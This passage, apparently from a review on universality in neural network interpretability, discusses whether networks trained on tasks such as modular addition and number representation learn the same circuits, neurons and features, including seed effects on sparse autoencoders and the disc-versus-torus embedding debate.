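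In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda reported mixed evidence for universality in similar tasks, including combining permutations. All their networks drew on the same family of circuits, but which circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and others later examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. We therefore need to be confident that researchers have correctly identified each network's algorithm before we ask whether two networks use the same one.

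### Number patterns that a network can't use

The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained shared the transformer's period-10 pattern but not its readable last digits. To show how this can happen, Fu and colleagues wrote each number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is its last digit, and gave it the embedding

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m.$$

The period-10 pattern depends only on $A$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, numbers with the same last digit form tight, separate groups. If $B = 1$ instead, the pattern is just as strong, but 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the embedding 3.

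In the LSTM, the variation among numbers with the same last digit hid the pattern in much the same way. The readable last digit is more informative than the periodic patterns, because the LSTM learned from the same text without acquiring it. Comparing only the periodic patterns would have suggested that the two networks represent numbers alike. Where training does produce readable digits, the result holds for networks with 124 million to 671 billion weights.

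### Neurons and features that recur

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons in GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded activity over 100 million tokens and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi implies that this share would be far larger if nearly every neuron were indispensable and the models' layers were related by a linear map. Most of the neurons are therefore either replaceable or in layers that aren't related this way.

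Matching neurons also turn up in different vision models. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) describes a study of these "Rosetta neurons" that found more of them in larger and better models, especially in the final layers. But in language models, Usama and Chang found that agreement falls in later layers. They suggest that language models share perception but not reasoning, much as mammals have similar early visual areas but different ways of acting on what they see. The two studies used different measures and different kinds of model, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast.

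A feature may also be spread across many neurons, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activity down into features. But training an autoencoder also depends on a random seed. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one Llama model, changing only the seed, and in one case found that only 30 percent of the features were shared. So if two language models seem to share few features, the difference could come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

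### Does the choice of level make the claim trivial?

*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues that most disputes about convergence are over the level of description at which networks count as "the same", not over the facts. This fits some of the disagreement about clocks and pizzas, but whether attention multiplies the coordinates is a factual question. A better way to judge a claim of universality is to ask whether a network could do the task perfectly and still violate the claim.

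| What modular addition networks might share | Could an accurate network lack it? |
|---|---|
| Correct sums | No |
| A number of frequencies that grows as $\log n$ | Yes. A lookup table has none, and one-layer networks without learned embeddings use all 29 |
| A disc or torus in the first layer | Yes, if attention multiplies the coordinates |
| The same frequencies | Yes. Two networks that each chose four of the 29 at random would match about once in 24,000 pairs |

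The first claim is trivial because researchers selected the networks for their accuracy. The logarithmic claim is not trivial, and it fails for the one-layer networks. The claim about the disc or torus is largely uninformative for networks that pass circular embeddings straight to the first layer, because that layer starts with a linear map, so its inputs must form either a torus or a flattened one. For networks with attention, the result could have been different.

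Physicists also choose a level of description when they compare critical exponents and ignore critical temperatures, and the renormalization group justifies their choice. We can ignore which frequencies a network uses for a similar reason. If we multiply every number by 17, modulo 59, all the sums remain correct, but a circle with frequency 17 becomes one with frequency 1. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another.

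No comparable argument shows that the difference between the disc and the torus is irrelevant. The difference affects how confidently a network adds. Networks with a torus respond about equally to all pairs of numbers, but flattening the torus into a disc brings different pairs together near the center, where neurons respond weakly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the disc as a flattened torus and treat both shapes as one universal kind of structure.
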